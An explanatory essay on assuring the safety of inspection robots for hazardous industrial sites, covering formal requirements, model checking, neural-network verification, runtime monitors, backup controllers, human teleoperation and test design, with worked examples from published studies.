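Few robot engineers write temporal logic by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English, which it translates into logic. Each sentence must name a component and the required response. It can also state when the requirement applies, what triggers it and how soon the response must follow.

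Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, applied FRET and several proof tools to the design of an indoor rover that looks for hot spots on a square grid and recharges when necessary. They identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements. They invented the rover for the study, so the results concern a design, not a working machine.

Most of the requirements looked simple in ordinary English, but translating them into FRET raised many questions about their exact meaning. One required the rover to select the charging station as its next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The FRET version applies only when the flag changes from false to true, so a rover would satisfy it even if it selected the charging station and then switched to another destination one step later, with its battery still low. Other requirements may rule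 this out, but the ambiguity is easy to miss in the English sentence.

Another requirement was to visit every *reachable* hot spot. This wording is reasonable, since a robot cannot visit places it cannot reach, but an inspection robot on a platform could satisfy it while skipping every gauge behind a closed door. The duty holder would also need to require the robot to report what it skipped.

An aircraft engine controller followed the same pattern as the rover. Farrell and colleagues started with 14 requirements and 20 test cases from an industrial partner and ended up with 42 formal requirements.

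The hazard analysis and the choice of tools also changed the rover's design. The team added a component that checks the map for contradictions, such as a charging station in the same place as an obstacle. They replaced pairs of coordinates with single cell numbers, which the proof tools handled more easily.

The proofs themselves had mixed results:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Never run out of battery | Proof for the navigation system within seconds |
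| Visit every reachable hot spot | Proof only for grids up to 4 × 4 cells |
| Never hit an obstacle | No proof for the whole rover, only for the planner's routes |

State explosion limited the second proof. Bourbouh and colleagues report that it took about nine hours for 16 cells and had not finished after two days for 25, while the battery proof took about four seconds for 25 cells. Even a modest platform deck would need far more than 25 cells.

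For the planner, the team used theorem proving, which derives general statements by logical steps instead of listing states. This avoided the state explosion and let them prove that the planner never routes the rover through a cell marked as an obstacle. They could not extend the proof to the whole rover because they had no model of the vision system that marks the cells. They also left the accuracy of the rover's position to physical testing, although everything else depends on it. If the rover is half a metre from where its software places it, it could hit an obstacle even though the planned route avoids every marked cell.

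### A small agent that can stop a real robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a formally verified decision program on a physical robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini intended for routine inspection at a British nuclear site. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework that passes messages between the parts of a robot's software. Many of its ready-made packages have no formal proof. The team left the ordinary packages unchanged and added a small, separate safety system that can overrule them.

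The ordinary control system uses a laser scanner to estimate where the robot is on a stored map. It then plans a path to the next inspection point and sends speed commands to the wheels. Sensor noise and errors in the position estimate can bring the robot too close to objects.

The safety system is an agent written in Gwendolen, a programming language in which a program stores facts, called beliefs, and has plans for acting on them. When the scanner measures anything less than 5 cm away, the agent receives the belief "too close". Its only plan is then to send a stop signal and add the belief "stopped". A third program, between the path planner and the wheels, normally passes the speed commands on unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

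The team used a model checker to examine all possible behaviours of the agent program and confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They also rewrote the core of the program in the middle in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that this version sets every outgoing command to zero while a stop request is in force and otherwise passes commands through unchanged.

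The first proof would still hold if the robot had already hit the obstacle. The original requirement was to stop *immediately*, but the model checker cannot express time limits, so the team proved "eventually" instead. At 0.5 m/s, a robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" after sending the command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped.

The proof about the program in the middle has a different weakness. It covers the Dafny version, but the robot runs a Python program. In the Dafny version, only an explicit all-clear message ends a stop, whereas according to the paper, the real robot moves again once stop signals cease. The difference may be harmless, but a person has to notice it because the proof checker doesn't process the Python code.

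The team tested the complete system on a mission with three inspection points, first in a simulated nuclear waste store. The ordinary navigation software brought the robot too close to walls and objects so often that the team adjusted its settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, the team then moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time, but the paper does not report how many times. The tests are good evidence that the ordinary software needed a guard and that this guard works in simple cases, but only weak evidence about rare failures. The team has not yet tested the guard with deliberate faults.

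The prototype's two systems also share a scanner and a computer. If the scanner misses a thin cable across the walkway, the path planner and the safety agent both miss it. *Safe-ROS* allows separate hardware in principle, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* treats physical separation as a requirement for this nuclear application.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job as their agent, but they want to use the approach for tasks a cut-off cannot do, such as sending the robot back to a door. A gas platform needs this kind of behaviour because a legged robot stopped on a stair is not in a safe state. However, it makes it much harder to keep the safety system independent of the parts it is supposed to guard against. The safety system can stop a wheeled robot just by blocking its speed commands, but to bring a legged robot to a refuge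 it has to rely on some of those parts, including position estimates and a learned walking controller. The team suggests storing a route inside the safety system, which would help with planning, but the robot would still need the learned controller to walk.

### How likely the robot is to finish its round

The proofs described so far give yes-or-no answers, but a duty holder may also want a number, such as how often the robot will complete its round. Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability or a rate to each step in the model and calculates this number over all possible paths.

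Suppose a short round has four checkpoints. At each one the robot fails with probability 0.02, for example because glare hides a gauge, and it recovers from half of these failures by trying again. The probability of a failure without recovery is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the robot gets through one checkpoint with probability 0.99 and through all four with probability

$$0.99^4 \approx 0.961$$

In practice, engineers rarely know the failure probability this exactly. If they know only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the result lies between about 0.904 and 0.980. The uncertainty matters much more on the 20-checkpoint round from the gas platform example:

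| Failure probability per checkpoint | Success with 4 checkpoints | Success with 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.905 |
| 0.02 | 0.961 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.904 | 0.603 |

The robot's chance of failing to finish the longer round could be anywhere between 10% and 40%. That range is too wide for the duty holder to decide sensibly how many of the technicians' rounds to cut.

The multiplication also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that they all come from a dirty lens, which spoils every reading on 2% of rounds, and that retrying never helps. The failure probability per checkpoint is still 0.02, but the 20-checkpoint round now succeeds with probability 0.98 instead of 0.818. So wrongly assuming independence can change the result more than an error in the failure probability.

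These sums need only a pocket calculator. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM becomes useful when the model includes repeated attempts, a falling battery level and choices that depend on earlier failures.

### Updating the estimate during a mission

A robot gathers evidence about its own failure rate as it works and could use it to decide whether to continue. This was still a research idea a few years ago. In *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics*, Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2021) surveyed robots for offshore wind farms and found none that could certify its own state of health during a mission.

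Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) developed a method for doing this in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans off marine growth with a water jet. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail harmlessly or, in rare cases, seriously damage the chain or the vehicle. The model describes these events by their rates, the number of times each happens per unit of time.

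Harmless failures are common enough to count. Engineers start with an estimated rate λ₀ and decide how many hours of observation, t₀, that estimate is worth. After the vehicle has observed n failures in t hours, the new estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

Suppose the engineers estimate a rate between 0.1 and 0.3 failures per hour and give this estimate the same weight as 10 hours of observation (t₀ = 10). The vehicle then fails 12 times in 40 hours. The lower estimate becomes (1 + 12)/50 = 0.26 and the upper one (3 + 12)/50 = 0.30, so the range is one fifth as wide as before. The method can also use a range for t₀ when experts disagree about how much to trust the starting estimate.

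Catastrophic damage needs different treatment because the vehicle should never experience it, which leaves no events to count. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require a complete probability distribution for the damage rate before the mission. With no events to correct it, the estimate would depend heavily on that initial distribution, which nobody can justify well. Zhao and colleagues' method requires only a partial statement from experts, such as that they are 90% sure the rate is below one per 10,000 hours. It then calculates the lowest and highest estimates of the rate after damage-free operation, across all distributions that fit this statement.

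The upper limit falls as damage-free hours accumulate, but never below the experts' own figure of one per 10,000 hours, because a true rate of exactly that value always fits their statement. This caution is sensible, and it means a duty holder cannot use the method to turn a vague expert opinion into a very low failure rate just by running the robot for a long time.

The researchers tried the method in a simulated mission with six chains. The vehicle had to keep the probability of catastrophic failure to 5% or less and its expected energy use within what remained in the battery. Within those limits, it had to clean as many chains as possible. Before each attempt at cleaning, it updated the rates and checked the possible plans for the rest of the mission. The third chain took three attempts:

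| Attempt at the third chain | Plans within the limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 8 | Cleaning failed |
| 2 | 7 | Cleaning failed |
| 3 | 5 | Cleaning succeeded |

The first failure ruled out the most ambitious plan, to clean every remaining chain that needed it, and the second ruled out two more. After each failure, the vehicle had less energy left and more reason to expect further failures, so it switched to plans that skipped some chains. With a fixed estimate of the failure rate, it would have accounted for the lost energy but not for the evidence that cleaning was harder than expected.

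This result comes only from simulation. It shows that the calculation works and runs fast enough for a six-chain mission, but not that the calculated ranges would contain the true rates at sea. The researchers chose the starting figures themselves, including about 88% confidence that the damage rate was below a very small value. Anyone using the method on a real robot would have to justify such figures and would need the expertise to build the underlying model.

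The number of plans doubles with each additional chain. An inspection robot that could visit or skip each of 20 checkpoints would have more than a million plans to compare, so it would need a simpler way to choose. If conditions worsen halfway through, for example because the water turns murky, the earlier successes also make the estimate too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a method that detects such changes and resets the calculation.

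### The gap between the model and the platform

The main objection to all these methods is that engineers prove things about a model, while people work beside a real robot on a real platform. The alarm model with two bays is a good example, because its 50-second worst case depends on assumptions that no model checker can test:

| Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The robot recognises the alarm at once | Siren tests along the whole route |
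| Each move takes 10 seconds | Timed walks on dry and wet stairs |
| The robot can tell whether the stair is clear | Perception tests with people and objects |
| The robot never falls | Walking trials and operating records |

If the robot needs 15 seconds to recognise the siren over the noise of a compressor, the worst case becomes 65 seconds and the robot misses its deadline, even though the proof contains no error.

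One reply to the objection is that engineers can write such assumptions down and check them separately. Many formal specifications already state that if certain things are true of the surroundings, the software guarantees a certain result. This is better than a general claim that the robot has "passed its tests", because a regulator can ask for evidence on each assumption. But it works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. The alarm model has no state for a fallen robot, so no search through it can produce a counterexample in which the robot falls.

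Runtime monitors can detect some broken assumptions during operation. Engineers can generate a monitor from the same formal requirement they used for the proof. On the platform, a monitor could alert the remote supervisor if the robot has not reached the stair head 10 seconds after the alarm. Bourbouh and colleagues suggest monitors for requirements they could not prove.

The best practical evidence for this comes from a robot arm designed to grasp spent rocket stages in orbit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. In the experiments, some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation also ran into the limits of the physical hardware. According to Farrell and colleagues, the monitors exposed mistakes in the requirements too, which the team then corrected. A proof would not have found those mistakes,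 since it takes the requirements as given. But a monitor can fail together with the robot. If both rely on a position estimate that wrongly places the robot in its bay, the monitor will not detect that the robot is standing on the escape route.

Engineers can also narrow the gap by verifying the program the robot runs instead of a separate model of it. The Safe-ROS team verified the Gwendolen agent this way, but they replaced the scanner data with simplified inputs and did not do the same for the Python program that passes on the speed commands. Even a fully verified program depends on an operating system, a message system and hardware that usually have no such proof. The Safe-ROS prototype ran on an operating system without functional safety certification. Nuclear site licensees or regulators would also have to accept the proof tools before they could be used in practice.

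None of these replies removes the objection, which defeats any claim to have proved a robot safe. It is a much weaker argument against using proofs at all, because simulations are models too, and physical trials cover only the sequences of events that somebody staged or that happened by chance. For a small decision program, model checking can rule out an entire class of mistakes, such as the robot walking back and forth between two bays. On a platform, it seems well worth using to check the rules on alarms, lost radio links and access to stairs, where a rare combination of events could block people's escape.

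A proof applies to only one version of the software, and the manufacturer may change the robot's rules several times a year. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a method for regenerating parts of the safety argument when the proofs change, using a nuclear inspection robot as an example. For simple rules, repeating a proof after an update may take only seconds, so the duty holder has little reason to accept a new version without a new proof.

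## Mathematical checks and run-time limits on learned behaviour

When a manufacturer changes a written rule such as "wait if the stair is blocked", an engineer can read the new version and repeat the proof. Retraining the walking controller slightly changes most of the numbers in a long file, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the robot will place its feet differently on a wet stair.

### How engineers train the learned parts

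The learned parts of a robot are mostly neural networks, which do simple calculations in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and often replaces negative totals with zero. The first layer receives sensor readings, and the last one produces, for example, a target angle for each joint. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs score well on some measure.

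Engineers usually train walking controllers in simulation, where falls do no damage. A program awards points for keeping to the commanded speed and staying upright, and deducts points for falls or jerky movements. After each batch of attempts, it makes small changes to the controller's weights that should earn more points. Engineers vary the friction, load and slope between attempts so that the controller does not depend on one type of floor. They then copy the weights to the real robot.

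The scoring formula, or reward, can be very short. *UNav-Sim* (2023), a paper on an underwater robot simulator, describes a vehicle that learned to follow a pipe from camera images. At each step it earned

$$r = 10 - 2e_p^2 - 2e_\psi$$

where e_p is its horizontal distance from the pipe and e_ψ its heading error. With the right heading, it earned 10 points directly above the pipe, 8 at a distance of 1 and only 2 at a distance of 2. Nothing in the formula specifies how to steer. After training, the vehicle followed a pipe about 20 m long through left and right turns, though not accurately.

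A reward also omits whatever the engineers did not think of. If the reward for a walking robot deducts the same number of points for every fall, the robot loses no more points for falling onto a worker than for falling onto an empty deck.

Vision systems usually learn from examples with known answers. In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a robot's position relative to pipes and valves from 3D scans. They generated artificial scans from a digital model of the site, so they knew the correct position for each one. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's estimate and that position. A person detector learns similarly from photographs in which people have marked every worker. If all those workers wear orange, the detector may learn to rely on the colour.

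Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, turn a camera image and a written instruction such as "close the valve" directly into movement. Developers usually start with a large network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. No code defines what "close" means, and "shut the valve" might produce a different movement. Accepting written instructions makes a robot useful for odd jobs, but it gives the duty holder another kind of input that nobody can list in full.

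All these networks run on ordinary code that only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. The same code could run a network that makes a robot walk well or one that makes it fall over, so a reviewer can confirm that every line is correct without learning anything about how the robot behaves on stairs.

### Putting bounds on a network's output

Neural-network verification checks a network on a whole range of inputs at once, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Engineers choose the range, and a tool calculates the lowest and highest values that can occur in each layer, then compares the bounds on the output with a limit.

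Take a tiny invented network that sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, from two scaled sensor readings:

$$\text{speed} = 0.5\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + 2\max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the speed must not exceed 0.3 m/s.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ − x₁ | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
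| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The limit holds for every combination of readings in the range. No number of tests could establish that, because there are infinitely many combinations.

Simple bounds can also fail to prove something true. If x₁ can now go down to 0.3 and x₂ up to 0.4, the first maximum can still reach 0.5 and the second can reach 0.1, so the calculated upper bound is 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.45 m/s. This is above the limit, although the network never exceeds 0.25 m/s. The bound is too high because it adds the two highest values, even though x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive.

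One remedy is to split the problem into cases. When x₁ is the larger reading, the speed is at most 0.25 m/s, and when x₂ is larger, it is at most 0.2 m/s. Both are within the limit, so the proof succeeds. But each such maximum in a network can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

Another remedy is to use straight lines in place of fixed highest values. Write d for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.5. A tool can draw a line above each maximum and add the two lines, which gives

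$$\text{speed} \le \frac{5 + 2d}{24}$$

This is at most 0.25, so the proof again succeeds, this time without splitting. The lines fit less tightly in deeper networks, so the leading tools combine both methods, settling as much as they can with lines and splitting only what remains.

If x₂ can rise to 0.5, the property is false. A tool can return readings of 0.3 and 0.5 as a counterexample, because they give a speed of 0.4 m/s. It may instead run out of time and return no answer, which is not evidence for or against the property.

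### What current tools attempt

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives a good picture of the problems that researchers now set these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools from eleven teams and 3,618 checks on 553 networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe many of the same networks and what the tools have to prove about them:

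| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | An energy-like quantity keeps falling, so the drone settles |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice on turning meets stated conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to a simple formula |
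| Indoor robot vision | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements do not alter the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels do not alter the label |

A network can be included in the competition even if no tool proved the property. The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to check, because some checks on the 138-million-weight network change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer possibilities than changing the whole image.

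The drone is probably the closest of these to a robot that has to balance, and its network is by far the smallest. The network needs only six inputs because the drone moves in two dimensions and its motion model is itself a small network. A legged robot with twelve joints has 24 inputs from joint angles and speeds alone, and its feet repeatedly gain and lose contact with the ground. Proving that such a robot will stay upright on a wet stair seems a long way off.

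Developers made the vision transformers shallower and narrower than usual because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. According to Kaulen and colleagues, these smaller networks labelled only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Proving that a network's answer is stable is of little use to a worker if the answer is often wrong.

Verification tools can contain mistakes too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards only 10 for a correct one. It also includes a set of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so a claim to have proved one probably indicates a bug. Ladner and colleagues report that an AI coding assistant largely built the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. A duty holder should ask for evidence about the verification tool as well as the network.

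Rounding is another source of error, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while a robot's computer rounds every result. In the small example, the gap between 0.25 and 0.3 m/s leaves plenty of room for rounding error. A proof with a gap of a millionth would be much less convincing.

### Following the robot over time

A bound on one output cannot show that the robot will avoid a collision, because every movement changes what the sensors measure next. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that small errors in a position estimate can grow as they pass through planning and control.

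Closed-loop reachability analysis examines the controller and the robot together. Engineers start with a set of possible positions and speeds. They calculate bounds on the controller's output for that set, then use a model of the robot's motion to find every state it could be in one step later. The new set becomes the starting point for the next step. If none of the sets touches an unsafe region, the model is safe for the period covered by those steps.

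The sets tend to grow, however. Suppose a robot starts between 3.0 and 3.2 m from the edge of a stair and approaches it at 0.05 to 0.25 m/s:

| Time | Possible distance from the edge |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0–3.2 m |
| 4 s | 2.0–3.0 m |
| 12 s | 0–2.6 m |

After 12 seconds, the calculation can no longer rule out that the robot has reached the edge. The real controller may slow down as the robot gets closer, but this crude calculation allows the full range of speeds at every distance. Better methods track how speed depends on distance, or divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but they need more computing.

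*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) applies the method to a learned controller that steers a small underwater vehicle into a docking cage, in simulation and with a physical vehicle in a water tank.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and looks for cracks. The example comes from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. A neural network trained by trial and error steered the vehicle, issuing a new command every two seconds. The vehicle counted as safe if it stayed between 10 and 50 m from the pipe, the range of its sonar, for the next 30 seconds.

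The researchers divided the possible starting states into small boxes and ran the reachability analysis on each one. The boxes for which the analysis succeeded formed the region in which the proof applied. The proof assumed that the vehicle was inside this region and that its motion and measurements matched the model.

They then tested how much these assumptions mattered in 194 runs of a detailed simulator. The vehicle started 12 to 22 m from the pipe, heading towards it, and had to turn sharply. In about a third of the runs, a fin jammed and limited the turn, which broke the assumption about the vehicle's motion. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle had about a 6% chance of staying safe. The runs were deliberately difficult, so this figure does not apply to ordinary missions, but it shows that the assumptions were worth monitoring.

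The team built two runtime monitors. One estimated the probability that the vehicle was inside the proved region, and the other compared recent measurements with the model. The team multiplied their results to get an overall confidence in the proof. When one safe and one unsafe moment were picked at random, this confidence was higher for the safe moment about 82% of the time. For the separate monitors, the figures were 80% and 66%, so combining them added little to the better one. The combined result would be useful as an early warning but too weak as a worker's only protection.

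*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes related work in the programme on a cheap underwater vehicle, including the verification of networks that label parts of sonar images. It lists uncertain surroundings and incomplete sensor information as the open problems.

### Why "a worker is in view" is hard to specify

The steering network in Ruchkin and colleagues' study received two numbers, the heading and the distance to the pipe, rather than a sonar image. The proof assumed limits on how wrong these numbers could be. This made the analysis manageable, but the proof did not cover the perception software that has to produce the numbers.

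A speed limit is easy to write down because speed is a single number. No one can define by formula the set of images covered by the rule "if a worker is in view, the detector reports a worker". Engineers would first have to decide what counts as a worker in view. A person standing in the open clearly counts, but engineers would also have to decide about a boot sticking out from behind a tank or a reflection in a window. Even then, no simple condition on the pixels separates images with workers from images without them.

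The usual substitute is to start with one correctly labelled image and allow every pixel to change slightly. For the vision transformers, the permitted change was 1/255 of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. Such a proof can show that slight sensor noise will not make a detected worker disappear. It does not cover the same worker crouching or half hidden by a handrail, because those images differ from the original by far more than the permitted change. A detector that reported a worker in every image would also pass all these checks, but it would prevent the robot from ever moving.

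To cover larger changes, researchers put an image-generating network in front of the taxiing aircraft's controller. The network's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so a tool can check ranges of these four values instead of thousands of pixels. Something similar might work for a robot approaching a gauge, since the gauge looks much the same each time. It is less convincing for workers, because the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained nobody on a ladder, the proof probably does not cover people on ladders.

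For now, mathematical checks are most useful on controllers with a few numerical inputs. Evidence that a detector recognises people has to come mainly from statistical testing.

### A backup controller and a switch

Engineers can also restrict what a learned controller can do if they cannot fully verify it. The learned controller normally controls the robot, but a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that they have checked when the robot approaches a limit. Safe-ROS is a basic version in which the backup controller sets the wheel speed to zero. A safety filter instead changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary, for example by reducing the speed from 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s.

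This arrangement works only if the backup can reach a safe state from wherever the switch occurs. Even a perfectly verified brake, for example, must engage while the robot still has room to stop before an edge. Engineers therefore have to find the set of states from which the backup can recover, and the switch must allow for delay and act before the robot leaves that set.

On a flat deck this is a simple calculation. Suppose a robot walks towards the top of a stair at speed v. The switch checks its position every T_c seconds, the backup takes T_r seconds to react, and the robot then slows evenly to a stop in T_s seconds. The switch must act at a distance of at least

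$$v(T_c + T_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}vT_s$$

At 1.0 m/s, with a check every 0.1 s, a reaction time of 0.2 s and a stopping time of 0.5 s, this distance is 0.55 m. If engineers have proved that the controller never commands more than 0.3 m/s, and the robot keeps to that speed, the distance falls to about 0.17 m. A modest proof about a network can therefore greatly reduce the distance the switch must allow for.

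The safety argument does not depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller can be as complicated as the manufacturer likes. Retraining it does not affect the argument, as long as the backup, the switch and the robot's physical limits stay the same. For wheeled robots on level floors, this seems a better basis for safety than verifying the whole controller.

### Why the backup may fail on a stair

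On a stair, a legged robot has no equally simple backup:

| Backup | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | The legs go loose and the robot falls |
| Stand still | Firm footing, balance control and battery power | A foot is in the air or already slipping |
| Walk to a landing | A reliable walking controller and a clear landing | The walking controller caused the problem, or someone is in the way |

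Cutting the power never meets the condition, and standing still meets it only if the robot can get its feet into a stable position first. Walking to the landing relies on the most equipment, including parts that may already have failed.

Time is short as well. When a robot balances on two feet during a step, a rough model treats it as an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to tip, the distance x by which it is off balance grows as

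$$x(t) \approx x_0\, e^{t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{h/g}$$

where h is the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.5 m, τ is about 0.23 s. An error of 2 cm grows to 20 cm in roughly half a second, and a delay of 0.2 s before the backup takes over is enough to more than double it. A robot with three or four feet firmly on the steps has more margin, but a slip can remove that margin quickly.

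The backup therefore has to be able to balance. A manufacturer could use an older controller that plans each foothold by written rules, like the one on the 2018 ANYmal. Engineers can analyse such a controller more easily, but it may not be able to take over from the posture the learned controller leaves the robot in. They could restrict the learned controller to postures the backup can handle, but this would make the robot less agile. Manufacturers adopted learned controllers largely because they cope better with difficult ground. The backup is therefore likely to be weakest on the ground where the robot most needs it, which is a serious objection to relying on backup controllers for walking.

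False alarms are also riskier on stairs. Ruchkin and colleagues treat a false alarm as safe and only a missed alarm as dangerous. This is reasonable if the alarm only warns a supervisor or stops a wheeled robot. But if it triggers an abrupt change of controller halfway up a flight of stairs, a false alarm could cause the fall it was meant to prevent. Their study measured how well the monitors gave warning, but not whether a backup could recover afterwards.

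The safest time to use the switch is before the robot starts to climb. On the deck it can stand still or turn round, so it can safely refuse to climb if a monitor detects wet steps or an uncertain position.

### Giving a person more control

The backup can also be a person. Lee and colleagues built SPIRIT, a robot arm on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. They designed it with oil refineries in mind, where pipes and valves are often hard to reach. An operator controls the arm remotely by moving a second arm, which lets them feel the forces on the first, and wears a headset that shows the robot and its surroundings.

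When the vision system has a good estimate of where the valve is, the software helps to guide the arm towards it. The force command to the arm is

$$F = \alpha F_h + (1 - \alpha)F_a$$

where F_h comes from the person and F_a from the software. The share α is normally one half. If the vision system's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, α becomes 1 and the person has full control. The researchers set the threshold at the highest uncertainty they observed under normal conditions. The person can also change α with a foot pedal.

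Suppose the vision system places the valve on the wrong side, so the person commands 10 N to the left and the software commands 10 N to the right. With equal shares, the commands cancel out and the arm does not move, but with α at 1, the arm follows the person's command.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of teleoperation tried to grasp a valve without seeing the robot directly. An attempt failed if it took more than 500 seconds or the person gave up.

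| Condition | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teleoperation with a video screen | 87% | 160 s |
| Force feedback and headset, no guidance | 93% | 149 s |
| SPIRIT with guidance | 100% | 62 s |
| Vision failure, guidance stays on | 40% | 335 s |
| Vision failure, SPIRIT can turn guidance off | 100% | 78 s |

The difference between 40% and 100% is large even for a small group. But to protect the hardware, Lee and colleagues simulated the vision failure in the comparison condition by making the guidance shake ten times a second, instead of letting a failed vision system steer the arm. They acknowledge that a real error could make the target jump suddenly and damage the robot, so the 40% might be too high.

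The method depends on the uncertainty estimate rising whenever the vision system is wrong. The estimate did rise when the researchers added heavy noise to the 3D scans, including in a mock-up where the operator had no warning. In one of those tests, vision failed for more than 10 seconds and the operator still finished moving a heavy object. Noise of that kind is fairly easy to detect, but if the vision system mistakes one valve for a similar one, the estimate may stay low and the software would keep guiding the arm towards the wrong valve. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested the estimates outdoors with naturally occurring failures.

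SPIRIT also assumes that the person can do the job without help from the software. This is plausible for grasping a valve, where the arm can usually stay still while the person looks again. The assumption would fail for balancing a legged robot, because a remote supervisor cannot correct a slip within half a second over a radio link. SPIRIT avoids this problem because its platform steadies itself whoever controls the arm.

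A duty holder who wants a legged robot to turn valves could copy that separation by requiring the robot to stand on a level deck before its arm starts work. The person would then take over only the arm, while the robot's controller kept it balanced. The controller would still have to counter the force of the work, which reached about 50 N when SPIRIT closed a valve in the mock-up.

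## Simulation and repeated trials: how much testing can show

A duty holder has to rely on testing to judge whether a learned controller will keep its footing on wet grating and whether a learned detector will recognise a crouching worker, because no proof establishes either. Each test shows what happened in one situation, and the way engineers choose the tests largely determines how much even a thousand of them show about situations nobody tried.

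### A test programme for a staircase

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a learned walking controller on stairs before the robot goes offshore. The operating domain determines what the engineers have to vary:

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Steps | Painted steel, grating, corroded grating |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, lamps only |
| Weather | Dry, rain, salt spray, strong wind |
| Obstacle | None, hose on a step, person on the landing |
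| Fault | None, dirty lens, lost radio link, weak motor, late sensor data |

These values give 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 540 combinations. At 300 climbs each and one minute per climb, testing all of them would take 2,700 hours. A simulator can run thousands of climbs at once, so engineers usually test widely in simulation and repeat a smaller selection on hardware. They can also cover every *pair* of values, such as low sun with a dirty lens, in little more than 20 climbs, but they may then miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine.

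A robot's response to faults needs its own tests. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection project in which a drone had to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. The project team combined laboratory experiments with a simulator that models the mine, the drone's controls and obstacles, including people.

Engineers should also decide what counts as a failure before the first run. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse a fall afterwards because the step was unusually slippery. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), a study of ANYmal D, registered its main analysis before measuring the controllers. The definition of failure also matters. In simulated tests in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026), a run failed only if the robot's torso touched something,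 and a robot still upright after 40 seconds passed. On a real stair, a duty holder would also want to count slips, blows to the legs and climbs that never reached the top.

### Estimating a failure rate or searching for failures

Engineers can sample test conditions at random, in the proportions the robot will meet at work, or they can look for conditions in which it fails. Only random sampling gives a direct estimate of how often the robot will fail.

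Suppose rain and low sun coincide on 1% of climbs. The robot falls on half of those climbs and on 1 in 1,000 of the others, so its overall failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.6\%$$

A random sample of 1,000 climbs would contain about six falls. A search program that spent 90% of its runs on rain with low sun would record falls in about 45% of its runs, which does not measure how often falls happen in a normal month on the platform. But the search finds the problem much faster. Five climbs in rain and low sun have a 97% chance of revealing it, while random sampling needs nearly 700 climbs for the same chance.

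A search that finds no failures does not give a failure rate either, because it may not have covered the dangerous conditions. Engineers can estimate the rate from targeted tests if they sample randomly within each condition and know how often each condition occurs, as in the calculation above. That requires good records of the site's weather, lighting and traffic.

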